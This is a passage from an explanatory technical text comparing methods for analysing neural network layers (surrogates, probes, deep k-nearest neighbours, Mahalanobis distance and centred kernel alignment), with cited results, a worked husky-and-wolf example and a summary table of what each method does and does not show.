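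Whoever fits a probe has to decide which property to look for, and may find it simply because it is easy to find. A surrogate avoids this difficulty because it is fitted to the network's own output. For the same reason, it can't be used to study anything the network doesn't output, such as whether a language model represents a word's part of speech.

### Neighbours, distances and similarity between layers

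Analysis of the feature space looks at how a layer arranges its inputs, without fitting a model to the network's decisions.

**Nearest neighbours.** This approach finds the training examples that the network represents most like a given input. Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, find the 75 nearest training examples at every layer and, for each candidate class, count how many have a different label. They then compare this count with the counts for a separate set of labelled images. If an image has 20 neighbours with labels other than "dog", and 150 of 750 comparison images have at least 20 neighbours with labels different from their own, the image's score for "dog" is 150/750 = 0.2. They predict the class with the highest score and call that score the prediction's credibility.

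The method classifies an input by the true labels of its neighbours, so as a classifier it is closer to a probe than to a surrogate. On photographs of house numbers, it was slightly more accurate than the network (90.9% against 90.6%). Its main advantages are that a person can look at the neighbours and that low credibility can warn of an unfamiliar input.

The warning is unreliable when someone tries to defeat it. In *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, Sitawarin and Wagner (2019) altered images of handwritten digits by at most 0.2 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1. Accuracy fell from 98.83% to 17.44%. Average credibility fell from 0.66 to 0.10, but Sitawarin and Wagner could not use it to filter out the altered images without losing a lot of accuracy on ordinary ones.

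**Distance from the training data.** Are this input's activations far from those the network produced in training? A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which in squared form is

min over classes c of (h − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)ᵀ

where μ_c is the average activation vector for class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which describes how activations vary and vary together. A deviation counts for less in a direction where activations normally vary a lot.

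People often use this distance to detect new kinds of input, which is a different problem. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a ResNet-18 on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tried to detect photographs of dogs. The AUC was 0.537, barely better than chance. Training had never required the network to tell dogs from cats, so it gave them similar activations. In networks trained on ImageNet, keeping only the most useful directions improved detection by more than ten points on average, but those directions differed for each kind of unusual image, so one would have to know in advance what to look for.

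A user may want to check whether a new input resembles those on which the surrogate's fidelity was measured. If it is far from them, the user has good reason to doubt the surrogate's fidelity on that input, though closeness provides little reassurance.

**Similarity between layers.** Do two layers arrange the same inputs in the same way? Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced centred kernel alignment (CKA) for this. Let X and Y hold the activations of two layers, with one row per input, and subtract each column's average. In its linear form,

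CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. This amounts to computing the dot product of every pair of inputs in each layer and comparing the two resulting tables. The score is 1 if the layers differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale. Kornblith and colleagues used it to match up corresponding layers in networks trained from different random starts.

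CKA scores can be far too high when there are few inputs and many activations. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, got a score of 0.976 for two unrelated sets of random numbers, with 200 inputs and 8,192 activations. With so many activations, each input's dot product with itself is far larger than its dot products with the others, so the two tables of dot products look alike even when the activations are unrelated. For n inputs and d random activations, the expected score is roughly d/(d + n), which here is 8,192/8,392 = 0.976. A corrected version of the formula gave 0.001.

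Even the corrected score is hard to interpret. It ranged from 0.61 to 0.80 between seven language models with no common origin. Low scores can also mislead. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023) describes how, given two identical sets of activations, moving the activations for a single input in one set can bring CKA close to zero without making the classes harder to separate. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that networks computing the same function can have a CKA arbitrarily close to zero.

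*No Free Efficiency* (2026) cautions that a high CKA between neighbouring layers shows only that they have a similar geometry. It does not show that the later layer is dispensable, which matters when choosing a cut. Model stitching is a more direct test that joins the early layers of one network to the late layers of another through a small fitted layer and checks whether the result still works. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) finds that CKA can differ considerably from similarity measured this way.

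### The same layer examined in each way

One photograph of a husky in snow turns on the wolf network's snow unit but not its muzzle unit. The probe correctly classifies it as a husky, while the surrogate classifies it as a wolf, as the network does. The photograph's nearest neighbours are the other 114 photographs with the same two activations. Of these, 94 are huskies, so a vote would also give "husky", but someone who looked through them would notice the snow too.

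If both classes share one covariance matrix, the photograph's squared Mahalanobis distance from the average husky is 5.2. The distance for a husky without snow is 0.4, so this photograph is unusual. A cat on a sofa would switch off both units and also get 0.4, so by this measure it would look like a typical husky.

CKA compares whole layers, so it gives no result for a single photograph. CKA is 0.84 between this layer and a layer with only the snow unit, and the same between this layer and one with only the muzzle unit. Yet of the two units, only the snow unit is enough by itself to reproduce every answer the network gives.

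| Method | Question | Training target | What a high score shows | What it does not show | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate | What will the network answer? | the network's output | the readout matches the network on the tested inputs | that the readout and the tail use the same activations | no labels needed, but finding a small readout can be slow |
| Probe | Can a simple model read this property from the layer? | a label or property | the information is there and easy to extract | that the network uses it | a label for every input; fitting is usually quick |
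| Amnesic probing | Does the output depend on this property? | a label or property, for the probes that guide removal | the tail depends on the removed directions | that those directions carry only this property | many probes, further runs of the tail, and random controls |
| Nearest neighbours | Which training inputs have similar activations? | none; the vote uses true labels | the neighbours support the predicted class | that nobody has tampered with the input | storing activations for the training set and searching them for each input |
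| Mahalanobis distance | Are these activations unusual? | none; class averages need labels | the activations are far from every class average | that the input is of a new kind | one average per class and one covariance matrix |
| CKA | Do two layers arrange inputs alike? | none | the inputs have similar relations to one another in both layers | that the layers do the same job, or that either is dispensable | cheap, but needs many inputs or the corrected formula |
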